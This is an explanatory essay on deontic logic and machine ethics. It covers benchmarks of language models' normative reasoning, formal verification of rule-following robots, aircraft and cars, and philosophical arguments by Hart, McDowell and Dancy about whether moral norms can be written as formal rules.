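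The main argument for a formal logic is consistency. Bandara and colleagues concede that a model may give different verdicts on the same query because its output is partly random. A logic also fixes which inferences hold. Farjami and colleagues point out that in SDL, "you are obliged to submit the assignment" always implies "you are permitted to submit it", by axiom D. GPT-4o often failed to make this simple inference.

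### Eleven patterns of inference

In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki and colleagues gave five models from 2024 a premise and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Their 640 problems covered 11 inference patterns. Eight combine obligation, permission and negation, such as "you are not required to attend, so you are permitted not to attend". The other three, which involve "or", are Ross's inference, free choice, and the step from "you may learn to sing" to "you may learn to sing or dance".

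Some problems had sensible content, some contradicted common sense ("it is not obligatory to care for your children"), and some used invented words such as "flibbertigibbet". Without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o answered 84% of the problems correctly, scoring 94% on sensible content and 72% on content that contradicted common sense. When the prompt included a solved example of each pattern, it answered 97% of the problems correctly.

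GPT-4o also treated equivalent inferences differently. It accepted "not permitted, so not obligatory" in all 60 cases, but "obligatory, so permitted" in only 34 of 60. Both inferences hold exactly when nothing is both obligatory and not permitted.

### What the answer key counts as correct

The answer key contradicts SDL on all 160 of the 640 problems that use the three "or" patterns, because it counts free choice as valid and the other two patterns as invalid. A perfect theorem prover for SDL would therefore score 75%. The key matches many people's intuitions, but defenders of closure hold that Ross's inference is valid and merely misleading in conversation. Since logicians disagree about the inference, a model that accepts it is not making a reasoning mistake.

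Examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84% to 97%. It gave 82 more correct answers, 56 of them on the same three "or" patterns. One example was the letter case itself, with the answer that a duty to mail the letter does not imply a duty to mail it or burn it. With the examples, GPT-4o rejected the inference in all 40 Ross problems, up from 16 without them. The examples showed GPT-4o which convention the test used, so the improvement is weak evidence of better reasoning.

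Excluding these patterns also shrinks the effect of common sense. On the other eight, GPT-4o scored 96% with sensible content and 86% with content that contradicted common sense. Most of the remaining gap comes from the inference from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to", which GPT-4o accepted in all 20 sensible cases but only 9 of the 20 that contradicted common sense. This is a weakness for a machine that has to follow an institution's rules, since some of those rules will sound odd.

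Under the answer key, a model is also wrong if it is told that you must look after your health and refuses to conclude that you "can choose to" do so. But the refusal is reasonable, because "you can choose to" usually means that the act is optional, and an obligatory act isn't. The phrase may also explain part of GPT-4o's inconsistency, because its negation, as in "you cannot choose to lie in court", expresses a plain prohibition. It can't explain all of the inconsistency, because the benchmark has five ways of expressing permission and, if they are equally common, this one accounts for at most 12 of the 26 refusals.

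Newer models do much better on a related task. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki and colleagues, 2026) gave models a classic psychological test, choosing which cards to turn over to check a rule. For the rule "if blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", the correct cards are "blood" and "no gloves". The reasoning model gpt-oss-120b solved all 80 problems about obligations and prohibitions, and Qwen3-32B solved 79. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the models in the earlier study, solved 50.

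gpt-oss-120b scored only 70% on arbitrary rules about letters and numbers. The smaller gpt-oss-20b tended to pick cards that repeated the words of the rule. It picked the card that could reveal a violation 95% of the time when the rule had the form "if p, must not q", but 55% of the time for "if p, must q". The test covers only detecting violations, so it doesn't show how newer models handle permission or the word "or".

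### The effect of the word "must"

A model that reads rules directly also has to recognise which sentences express obligations. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi took about 440 everyday sentences, such as "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run", and made versions containing "must", "should", "ought to" or "have to". They asked models whether each sentence was "deontic". GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of the original sentences and 98% of the altered ones, and Llama 3.1 70B did so for 1% and 86%.

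The wording of the question probably explains much of this effect. Linguists class "ought to" as a deontic expression, so "yes" is a defensible answer even for the protein powder example. When Park and colleagues asked whether a sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o answered "no" for nearly all the everyday sentences, with or without the extra words. Some other models still showed the effect.

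The comparison with people is of limited use because the human scores measure how strong an obligation people perceived, while GPT-4o's measure how often it said yes. A hundred participants rated sentences from 1 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), and adding "must" raised their average for everyday sentences from 1.90 to 3.33. GPT-4o's corresponding scores, 0.10 and 4.90, are exactly its proportions of yes answers multiplied by five.

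The effect largely disappeared when the models were asked what someone should do. In one of 110 scenarios, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank but has a family emergency. Adding "must" made little difference to whether the models answered that the volunteer still had to go. Six models also did better on the original question when the prompt included four labelled examples and an instruction to reason. The average share of altered everyday sentences they called deontic fell from 88% to 28%.

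Models also use words like "must" and "should" less often than people do when giving advice. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) reports that human advice-givers used them about 50 times per 10,000 words, while eleven models used them between 13 and 34 times. The paper doesn't measure whether the models' advice was worse, but without these words a reader could easily mistake a real duty for a mild suggestion.

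### Real rules, with and without a solver

Short sentences about obligation leave out most of what makes a real rulebook difficult. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 6,232 questions about US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Housing accounts for 85% of the questions. The model receives the rules and the facts of a case, then either answers directly or writes a Prolog program that a solver runs to compute the answer.

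On the hardest questions, the best scores in the paper's summary are 44.4% for calculating tax and 46.6 macro-F1 for housing law, but its full results include slightly higher scores of 45.8% and 46.8. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" answers, and tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 50 on a balanced set of questions. The table gives GPT-5.1's results.

| Hard questions | Number | Direct answer | Prolog, no examples | Prolog, with examples |
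|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed (accuracy) | 35 | 16% | 44% | 33% |
| Baggage fee (accuracy) | 80 | 28% | 40% | 52% |
| Is a claim about tax correct? (macro-F1) | 30 | 54 | 20 | 29 |
| Immigration appeal (macro-F1) | 28 | 72 | 66 | 61 |
| Housing law (macro-F1) | 78 | 18 | 41 | 47 |

The Prolog solver helped most with baggage fees, where the same kind of calculation recurs and worked examples show how to encode it. With examples, o3 rose from 38% to 91% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 6% to 86%. For yes-or-no claims about tax, seven of the eight general-purpose models did better without Prolog. Results for tax amounts were mixed, with GPT-5.1 improving and Claude Sonnet 4.5 falling from 41% to 22%. All eight did better on housing law with Prolog, but none reached 50.

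The way Dou and colleagues selected the questions makes the comparison hard to interpret. They drew the hard questions from those on which o3, GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed at least once while writing Prolog, which puts the solver at a disadvantage. But they also dropped questions for which o3 couldn't write a Prolog program that gave the official answer in two attempts, which favours the solver. The hard sets are also small, and the margin of error for tax amounts is about 15 percentage points either way.

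Newer scores on the hard tax questions are higher and don't depend on Prolog. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) stored the tax rules in a file that models could search with ordinary software tools, and let the models do arithmetic in Python. GPT-5.2's score rose from 30% to 60%, GPT-5.1's from 54% to 69%, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 53% to 77%. The smaller Qwen3.5-35B's score fell from 34% to 11%. The ten-minute limit may explain part of that fall, since about a quarter of the open models' attempts with these tools ran out of time. The study did not cover housing law.

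GPT-5.1's direct score on the hard tax questions was 54% in this study and 16% in the original one. That gap is larger than most of the differences between methods, so scores from the two studies aren't comparable. The gains still suggest that part of Prolog's benefit is reliable arithmetic, which a model can get from Python without formalising the rules.

### Fewer wrong answers

A solver can be useful even when it produces fewer correct answers. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) counted a case as unanswered if the model's Prolog program failed to run properly or took more than ten seconds. These are the results for 100 tax calculations:

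| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, direct twice, accepted if the answers agree | 73 | 9 | 18 |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |

The Prolog solver gave o3 more correct answers and fewer wrong ones. For GPT-5, it mainly replaced answers, both right and wrong, with refusals. Asking GPT-5 twice and accepting only matching answers gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than Prolog did, so a system doesn't need a formal logic to determine when to refuse. A Prolog failure is also a crude warning, because it reveals broken code, but a program that misreads the law may run without error.

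Jurayj and colleagues estimated the cost per tax return, counting overpaid tax, penalties for serious underpayment, and $270 for each case the system left to a human. Using Prolog reduced the estimate from $6,432 to $47 for o3 and from $299 to $123 for GPT-5, though the margin of error on the $299 estimate is nearly as large as the estimate.

The model has less to get wrong if people encode the rules in advance. *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) used tax rules that experts had written in Prolog, so the model only had to translate the facts and the question. The researchers also changed amounts in the rules and the cases, because a model may have memorised published test questions. Models combined with a solver were more robust to these changes than models that answered directly. The solver's advantage was large for GPT-4o but small for GPT-5.1 and Gemini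 3 Pro, so accuracy alone is becoming a weaker reason to use a solver.

### What a solver can and cannot repair

The stronger reasons for using a solver are that it always returns the same answer for the same program and that its trace lets a reviewer see which rules and facts produced that answer. However, if the model writes a new program for each case, the program itself may vary.

Writing a model's answers in logical notation doesn't provide these benefits without a solver. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) does this with a model's answers to a moral question and reports a clash between two of them. One makes respecting the right to the truth unconditionally obligatory, while the other makes telling the truth possibly obligatory under certain conditions. Even if both refer to the same duty, the formulas are compatible, because whatever is obligatory is also possibly obligatory. A model finder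 such as Nitpick could have shown that they are compatible.

A solver cannot correct a wrong reading of the rules or the facts. Dou and colleagues examined the DeonticBench questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt with Prolog. In housing law, the models applied the wrong rule in more than 90% of these cases. For tax amounts, a wrong rule or a wrong fact, such as the taxpayer's filing status, accounted for 73% of the failures when the models were given examples and 87% when they were not. The solver's trace makes such mistakes easier to find, but only if someone compares it with the original documents.

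A hospital with a stable manual would therefore gain most from encoding its rules once, having staff check them, and using a language model only to enter the facts of each case. But if the model records that a confused patient has consented, the solver will classify the treatment as permitted every time.

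## What verifying ethical rules shows about behaviour

A hospital that has encoded its rules will want evidence that a robot programmed with them obeys them. Engineers can test the robot or use formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. Several groups have verified machines that follow ethical rules, but their proofs establish less about behaviour than a summary such as "verified to be ethical" suggests.

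### What a verification result states

In *Trustworthy AI*, Almahasneh, Garcia and Jelínek write the verifier's question as E, M ⊨ P. M is a program or an abstract model of one, E describes its environment, and P is a formula for the desired property. If the answer is yes, P holds in every run of M, provided the environment behaves as E describes. The result doesn't cover a different program, a different environment or an unspecified property.

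Model checking answers the question by following every possible step from every state the program can reach. If some run breaks P, the checker returns that run as a counterexample. Unlike a series of tests, a completed search cannot miss a fault within M and E. P usually contains temporal operators. □p means that p is true now and at every later moment, and ◇p means that p is true now or at some later moment. For example, if d means that a robot gives a double dose, □¬d means that it never gives one.

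A checker that examines a model of a program can miss faults that exist only in the code. Dennis and colleagues avoided this problem with AJPF, a tool that runs a Java program on a modified virtual machine and explores its execution paths directly.

### A robot, two humans and a hole

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield applied AJPF to the consequence engine, the governor that simulates a robot's possible actions and ranks their outcomes. The original engine was a Python program, but AJPF needs Java and a finite number of states, so they wrote a new engine and replaced the original robots' arena with a much simpler world.

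This world is a five-by-five grid with a hole in the central square. The robot and two humans start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move in a straight line to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The robot cannot reach its goal in a single move. For every possible move, the engine works out which squares the robot would cross and whether anyone would collide or fall.

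The checker proved that the robot always reaches its goal. It could not prove that no human ever falls into the hole, because in some situations the hole lies between the robot and the human, and the robot would fall in on the way.

The researchers proved that whenever the robot believes that human 1 is in danger and that it has a safe path to human 1, it never comes to believe that human 1 has fallen. The same holds for human 2. To state this property, they had to add signals to the simulation that indicate to the robot when a human is in danger and when a safe path exists. The signals don't influence what the robot does, and they come directly from the simulated world, not from a camera that could make errors.

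They then exported the program to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. Human 1 never falls, while human 2 falls with probability 0.71875. The guarantee for human 2 still holds because it applies only when the robot believes it has a safe path.

The difference between the humans is an accident of the set-up. A human has to move at least once before the robot can detect any danger, and the robot's first move is always to the same far corner, the safe square closest to its goal. The hole then blocks its way to human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that the results would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. They also had not expected to prove the guarantee for both humans, since a robot that could reach either of two people in danger would have to leave one at risk, but the robot never faces that choice in this grid.

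The probabilities also differ greatly from the rescue rates in the physical trials, where the robot could not cross the arena in one step and the "humans" moved steadily towards the hole.

In a further experiment, the researchers removed the grid and checked the engine alone. The engine chose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four predicted outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision and the robot in a collision. This gave 16 possibilities for each action and 65,536 in total. The researchers used AJPF to prove that the engine selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole only if every alternative is predicted to do the same. It selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every alternative is predicted to put the robot or a human in the hole, or to involve a human in a collision.

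This is the more useful result because it doesn't depend on the grid and would apply to any robot that runs the same engine. But it concerns the simulator's predictions, not what actually happens. If the simulator never predicted a fall, the engine would satisfy the property even while people fell. The engine also looks only one action ahead, so it can choose a harmless action that leaves it with only harmful ones. The robot's move to the far corner, which cuts it off from human 2, shows how this can happen.

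### An aircraft and the plans it knows about

Earlier work on ETHAN, which ranks an uncrewed aircraft's plans by the principles they violate, produced a theorem that sounds stronger. The agent never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it picks the least unethical one.

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verified this for one scenario in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. An intruder approaches the aircraft head-on. The Rules of the Air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps approaching after the aircraft turns. The agent has no ordinary plans left, so it requests more from a planner, which returns three. Each plan is labelled with the ethical concerns it might violate, and a higher rank means a worse violation.

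| Plan | Concerns it might violate (rank) |
|---|---|
| Turn left | Rule to turn right (2) |
| Emergency landing | Rule to stay above 500 feet (2), collision with objects on the ground (3), collision with an aircraft (4) |
| Return to base | Collision with an aircraft (4) |

The agent turns left and, if that fails, returns to base. The checker let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so it covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. It explored 54 states and took less than half a minute for each of four properties, one per concern. Together, these properties mean that if the chosen plan violates a concern, every untried plan violates one at least as serious.

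These four properties are weaker than the theorem. If turning left has failed and the agent chooses the emergency landing, all four still hold, because returning to base also risks hitting an aircraft. But the landing violates two further concerns. Dennis and colleagues say that more properties of this kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical plan.

The agent "knows" that a plan is unethical only if the planner has labelled it so, and the researchers hard-coded a simple planner for each scenario. If another aircraft were flying on the left and the planner omitted the label for a collision, the agent would turn left into it without violating the theorem. Likewise, "it has no ethical plan" means that the planner returned none that the agent hasn't already tried, although a better planner might have found one.

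The ranking also comes from outside the agent, and a second scenario shows how easily it can contain a mistake. An aircraft on a runway loses its brakes. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue into a manned aircraft. The paper's text gives damage to the aircraft itself rank 1 and a collision with a manned aircraft rank 4, so the agent turns left. The printed program swaps these two ranks. Under the paper's own rule for comparing plans, the agent would then continue into the manned aircraft.

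This is probably a slip in an abridged listing, and the scenario the researchers verified has its ranks in the right order. But a proof that the agent follows its ranking would succeed with either order. The checker can catch the mistake only if someone bases the property on a separate statement of the correct ranking.

### Whether a car has an obligation

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, check whether a car's controller has a given obligation, which is a separate matter from whether the car meets it. They use Horty's ought, under which an agent ought to see to it that p if every undominated action guarantees p. Their model of a controller is a finite set of states with actions that lead from one to another. Each step has a numerical weight, and the weights along a run determine the run's value. The algorithm has three steps:

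1. For each available action, calculate the best and worst values of the runs that begin with it.
2. Discard any action whose best value is lower than the worst value of another action.
3. Use ordinary model checking to test whether p holds in every run that begins with a remaining action. If it does, the controller has an obligation to ensure p.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked whether a published controller for joining and leaving a highway has an obligation to avoid collisions. The controller prevents all collisions if every car uses it, but they allowed for other cars that don't. It then has no such obligation in any state where another car could still hit it, because nothing it does can guarantee safety. The obligation fails for the same reason even under the condition that no collision ever happens. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding collisions is a task for the cars as a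 group. They suggest a weaker duty for a single car, which is to refrain from deliberately ensuring a collision.

In a modified model, a collision happens only if the car refuses to yield and another driver is aggressive. When the weights strongly favour yielding, the car has an obligation to avoid a collision at the next step. When the researchers change the weights so that refusing to yield is also optimal, the car no longer has this obligation and is permitted to drive aggressively.

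Verification shows what the designer's weights imply, which is useful because few people could tell from a list of numbers that it permits aggressive driving. But in this logic, a car that always acts optimally meets all its obligations whatever the weights are, so meeting them is no evidence that the obligations are good.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also formalised part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Intel's proposed set of rules for self-driving cars. One rule is that drivers give right of way and never take it. An obvious formula makes it obligatory for each car either not to proceed or to have everyone's permission. But if a car is sliding on a wet road and can't avoid proceeding, this formula implies that it must make everybody else give way. They replaced it with a formula that forbids proceeding without right of way.

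Another problem with RSS itself is that it makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and other cars. In the formalisation, the car therefore need not refrain from helping to cause a crash between two others. It may "refrain from refraining", which in stit logic is equivalent to helping to cause the crash. A car could then swerve across two lanes and startle one driver into hitting another. Intel could reply that a rule about responsibility doesn't permit everything it leaves out. Even so, the analysis identifies a case that the rules should address before anyone builds a car to follow them.

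### Norms over time

Other researchers combine temporal operators with standard deontic logic. *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics* (Priya and Rao, 2025) gives each moment its own set of acceptable worlds, so the order of the operators matters. O□p means that p holds forever in every world acceptable now. □Op means that at each later moment, p holds in the worlds acceptable then. If a hospital will relax a rule next month, O□p may be true today while □Op is false.

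Priya and Rao used the logic to assess COMPAS, which predicts whether offenders will reoffend, and a system that predicts loan approvals. They wrote requirements for fairness and non-discrimination as formulas, and an automated prover tested these against facts drawn from real data and the systems' predictions. Both systems satisfied some requirements and failed others. The failures are more conclusive because one counterexample refutes a general claim, while a success covers only the data that the researchers encoded. A success also covers only what the requirement states, so a system can satisfy a ban on using gender while relying on other features that correlate with it.

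*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) applies the same approach to governing a study that uses people's financial data in mental health research. The study's obligations and prohibitions come mainly from an institutional ethics review and a data protection assessment, and software compiles them into constraints that a program can check. The constraints cover data collection and modelling but not deployment. In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith label an autonomous system's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and use a model checker to answer temporal questions about them. In *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic*, Soldà, Cabalar and colleagues (2025) use answer set programming to reason about norms and time together.

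These projects mostly start from norms somebody has already chosen. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a longer process, in which developers identify the relevant norms, translate them into concrete requirements, validate those requirements, build the agent, and verify it before deployment. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout an AI's development.

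Verification before deployment leaves open what happens afterwards. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, run a formal model of the rules alongside the robot and use it to correct the robot's behaviour. Their example is a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients through rehabilitation under nine rules. One applies when a patient stops exercising:

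- By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.
- If the patient did too few repetitions, it encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would like to do.
- If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

In simulation and on a real robot, the system followed its rules with negligible delay, and the designers could easily add or remove rules.

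### Perception and the world model

All these checks start from symbols such as "the human is in danger", which a real robot has to derive from its sensors. Dennis and Fisher observed that the case studies for the early ethical reasoners either used very simple methods to derive these symbols or had an oracle supply them.

Even an everyday rule can need a lot of interpretation. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) discusses a care robot that must not open the curtains while its user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed. In this system, users score each type of garment and set a threshold for being dressed. With a threshold of 0.8, a T-shirt (0.4) and trousers (0.5) are enough, but a hat (0.11) and one sock (0.12) are not. The robot estimates distress from age, heart rate, blood pressure and temperature. If it mistakes a fever for distress, it may open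 the curtains on an undressed user while still following its verified rule.

The best reply is to include the errors in the proof. If engineers measure how often a detector misses a person, they can add that rate to the model and calculate the probability of harm, as PRISM calculated it from the humans' 50% chance of moving. If a robot passes 200 people a day and its detector misses one person in a thousand, it will miss somebody about every five days. A hospital can use such a figure to decide whether the robot needs a second sensor. The figure is reliable only in conditions like those in which the engineers tested the detector. A runtime monitor can also stop the robot when two sensors disagree, but it won't detect an error that both sensors make.

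The model of the surroundings can also be wrong. The grid, for example, matched the physical trials poorly. One remedy is to combine methods. Webster, Cameron and colleagues proposed using both formal verification and flight simulation as evidence for certifying uncrewed aircraft. Simulation can test some cases in more detail after verification has checked every case in a simplified world.

Another remedy is to make the robot's surroundings more like the model. A hospital can limit a delivery robot to one corridor at walking pace and keep the side doors shut, so that the robot needs only a simple description of its surroundings. This is often the most practical remedy, although it rules out many useful jobs. The robot must also recognise when a door is open, because its guarantee then no longer applies.

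### The specification

Even with an accurate model, verification doesn't help if the property being checked is wrong. De Sanctis and colleagues designed their exercise rule so that the robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient. This avoids needless interruptions, and they acknowledge that the robot's ordinary control program should deal with severe problems. A proof that the robot follows the rule would not show whether that part of the program exists.

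Small changes in wording can matter as much. The original curtain rule applies when the user tells the robot to open the curtains. Assadi and Inverardi's rewritten version begins with "IF the user is dressed", so a robot that took it literally would open the curtains for dressed users who hadn't asked.

The grid study contains a subtler example, a bracket that closes too early in the printed formula for the conditional guarantee. As written, the formula covers only runs in which the robot believes at every moment that the human is in danger and within reach. No such run exists, because the humans have to move before the robot can detect danger. The formula would therefore be true even of a robot that never moved. The paper's explanation gives the intended meaning, so this may be only a printing error, but a model checker would have reported success for the faulty version too.

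Engineers can look for such mistakes by using the checker to test whether a rule's condition ever arises, and by deriving surprising consequences, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did for RSS. Establishing which properties an ethical machine should have is harder. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, argue that asking stakeholders for their values is not enough to guarantee a correct system, and they point out that some dilemmas have no agreed solution.

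### Learned components and enforcement

A neural network has no readable rules to verify and usually has far too many possible inputs to explore, but some properties of a system that contains one are still easy to prove. In the robot-arm governor of Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut, the program clearly sends the arm to its safe position whenever the risk score is high enough, but the language model behind the score missed about a third of the unethical tasks. The score also cannot exceed about 0.7, so if the threshold were set at 0.8, this property would still hold even though the governor would never stop the arm.

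A better strategy is to verify a governor that filters the network's proposals. The engineers assume that the network may propose anything and prove that the governor blocks every forbidden proposal. The check of the consequence engine in isolation was similar, since it covered every combination of predicted outcomes. *Mechanical Conscience* points out that shields, which filter a learning agent's actions, require a formal specification and a model of the environment. The earlier problems with specifications and models therefore remain, but the network itself no longer has to be trustworthy.

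Designers can also change what the network has learned. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* proposes a deontic logic for working out what a learning agent ought to do, where its behaviour conflicts with those obligations, and how to modify its policy to remove the conflict. Training with constraints is less certain to prevent violations, since it typically limits them on average and can still allow one after deployment.

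A proof about a robot's decision-making component covers only what the robot tries to do, not whether its motors carry out the decision. Some filters also correct the robot's actions too little. The one in *Mechanical Conscience* balances staying close to the originally proposed action against a penalty for breaking norms. Suppose the speed limit is 1 metre per second, the controller proposes 3, and the penalty is 2 for each metre per second over the limit. The filter minimises (u − 3)² plus the penalty, where u is the final speed. This gives u = 2, which is twice the limit. The penalty rate would have to be at least 4 to bring the speed down to 1.

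A physical limit on the motor is a safer way to prevent forbidden actions than a penalty. When an action is required, the rule language of De Sanctis and colleagues allows a deadline with a fallback. For example, a rule could require a robot to deliver a dose within ten minutes or otherwise call a nurse. This rule would cover a dropped syringe, provided that the robot can tell that the patient hasn't had the dose.

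### When proofs become cheap

Until recently, the effort of writing proofs helped to keep verified examples small. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that month, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). If AI can write proofs on this scale, engineers can try to verify much larger control programs in much more detailed worlds than a five-by-five grid.

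The Riemann hypothesis, however, is a short statement from 1859, and mathematicians agree on what it means. Anyone who trusts Lean can check that the formal statement and its definitions match the hypothesis, and let the computer check the millions of lines of proof. A hospital can't state "nobody may withhold pain medication from a patient who needs it" that precisely until people decide who judges the need and which duties take priority. AI can suggest formulas and search for their odd consequences, but a proof that a program satisfies a formula doesn't show that the hospital should adopt that formula. With the ranks in the printed runway program, an AI could prove that the aircraft always follows its ethical policy, even though the aircraft would steer into the manned plane.

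## Whether formal rules can capture moral norms

A programmer can correct the swapped ranks in the runway program by asking its designers what they meant. Some philosophers think such corrections would never end for moral norms, because no set of rules fully states what a decent person understands by "harm" or "kindness". H. L. A. Hart argued from how general words work, John McDowell from the nature of moral knowledge, and Jonathan Dancy from how reasons vary with context. None of them was writing about machines, but their arguments bear on any attempt to write a moral code as formulas.

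### Words with no settled edge

Hart's example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he argues roughly as follows:

1. A rule that guides many people in advance has to use general words, such as "vehicle".
2. Each such word has plain cases, which recur and on which people agree. If anything is a vehicle, a car is.
3. Other things share some features of the plain cases and lack others, such as a child's electric toy car.
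4. Rules for interpreting the word cannot settle all of these cases, because those rules also use general words.
5. So at some point whoever applies the rule has to choose.

Hart calls this feature of rules open texture. More careful drafting would not remove it, because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not decided what they want in every case. Lawmakers who ban cars from a park have chosen quiet over drivers' convenience, but they have not yet chosen between quiet and children's pleasure in toy cars. Defining a vehicle as anything with wheels and a motor would settle the question of toy cars "in the dark", as Hart puts it, and would also ban electric wheelchairs.

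A programmer who writes "vehicle" as an atom faces the same problem. The reasoner must determine whether the atom is true of the object at the gate, but the logic provides no way to do so.

In reply to Hart, Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, imagined people who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that this example goes further than toy cars because a truck plainly counts as a vehicle in ordinary speech, so it casts doubt on the plain cases as well as the borderline ones. If Fuller is right, a program needs information about the rule's purpose even when it can easily identify a vehicle.

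Hart thought that rules guide most conduct well. A rule against killing works because only a few circumstances, such as self-defence, change how we judge a killing, and we can list them. The rule about which side of the road to drive on works because having a clear rule matters more than which side it is. Where circumstances vary too much, the law sets a standard such as reasonable care and leaves people to apply it, though a court may correct them. For example, stopping, looking and listening is normally a sensible precaution, but perhaps not when you are driving to the hospital with a man who is bleeding to death.

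Designers can use Hart's division to test whether a norm suits a formula. "Never give a double dose" is a good candidate, unlike "Take reasonable care with frail patients," because few circumstances would change the verdict.

### Moral knowledge without a code

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, starts from a person who has a virtue such as kindness:

1. A kind person reliably sees what a situation requires. This takes more than noticing feelings, because sometimes what matters is that one person has a right, even though respecting it will upset another.
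2. If a code stated everything she knows, we could deduce each of her judgements from the code and the facts.
3. However subtle the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically struck her as wrong, and not necessarily because she had changed her mind.
4. So no code states everything she knows.

McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that a person's moral judgements could not be consistent without a rule. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004, 1008, and doesn't accept that he has made a mistake. His answers up to 1000 fit both the rule we had in mind and the one he was following. The rest of us continue the series in the same way because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing. If even arithmetic depends on this shared sense, moral judgement is not irrational for depending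 on it more obviously.

This answers the objection, but it doesn't establish the third premise. "Add 2" also depends on shared understanding, yet it is a good rule and a calculator can apply it. McDowell supports the premise with Aristotle's view that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and with his own view that a complete code is implausible. He is probably right about a whole human life, but a robot that delivers linen meets far less variety, so a complete code for it may be more plausible.

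McDowell also rejects general rankings of concerns fixed in advance, which many of the systems in earlier sections rely on. On his view, someone who misses a party to comfort a friend sees her friend's trouble as the important fact about the situation without relying on a ranking. A courageous person does not always weigh danger against duty, because the danger may be "silenced", meaning that it is no reason to run away in that situation. Horty's default logic can represent silencing as undercutting, but somebody has to write the rule that specifies when it happens.

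McDowell observes that people acquire this understanding from a few examples and some discussion of them, then apply it to new cases. Machine learning also works from examples, so his argument counts against hand-coded rules more than against moral machines in general. But if he is right, nobody could write down everything such a machine had learned as a list of rules.

### Reasons that change sides

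A moral principle about promises can take two forms. The absolute form states that every act of promise-breaking is wrong. The contributory form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* explains, states only that breaking a promise counts against an act, which may have other features in its favour. W. D. Ross accepted contributory principles, his prima facie duties, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* he saw no use in seeking exceptionless principles about what to do overall. Dancy doubts the contributory principles too:

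1. A fact that is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. If I borrowed a book from you, that is normally a reason to return it to you. If you had stolen it from a library, it isn't.
2. A contributory principle implies that a fact always counts in the same direction.
3. So morality does not depend on such principles.

Philosophers call the first premise holism about reasons, and the conclusion is a form of particularism. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples concern reasons that are not ultimate. Borrowing matters because the book belongs to somebody, and perhaps it always counts in favour of an act that it returns property to its owner. Crisp also finds it hard to deny that causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act. A machine could store that principle as a rule without exceptions,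 though it would still have to weigh the suffering against other considerations.

Even if holism is true, Dancy's conclusion doesn't follow. Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* applies default logic to Dancy's argument, and a theory with two defaults is enough to show why. One makes borrowing a book a reason to return it to the lender, and the other cancels that reason if the lender stole the book. Borrowing is then a reason to return the book in one case but not in the other, as holism requires, yet two general rules determine both results. Dancy needs the stronger claim that no finite list of such rules would cover every case, which is close to McDowell's third premise.

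Another motive for particularism, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, is that philosophers have long searched for moral principles and none has won wide agreement. This is weak evidence, since philosophers also disagree about particular cases.

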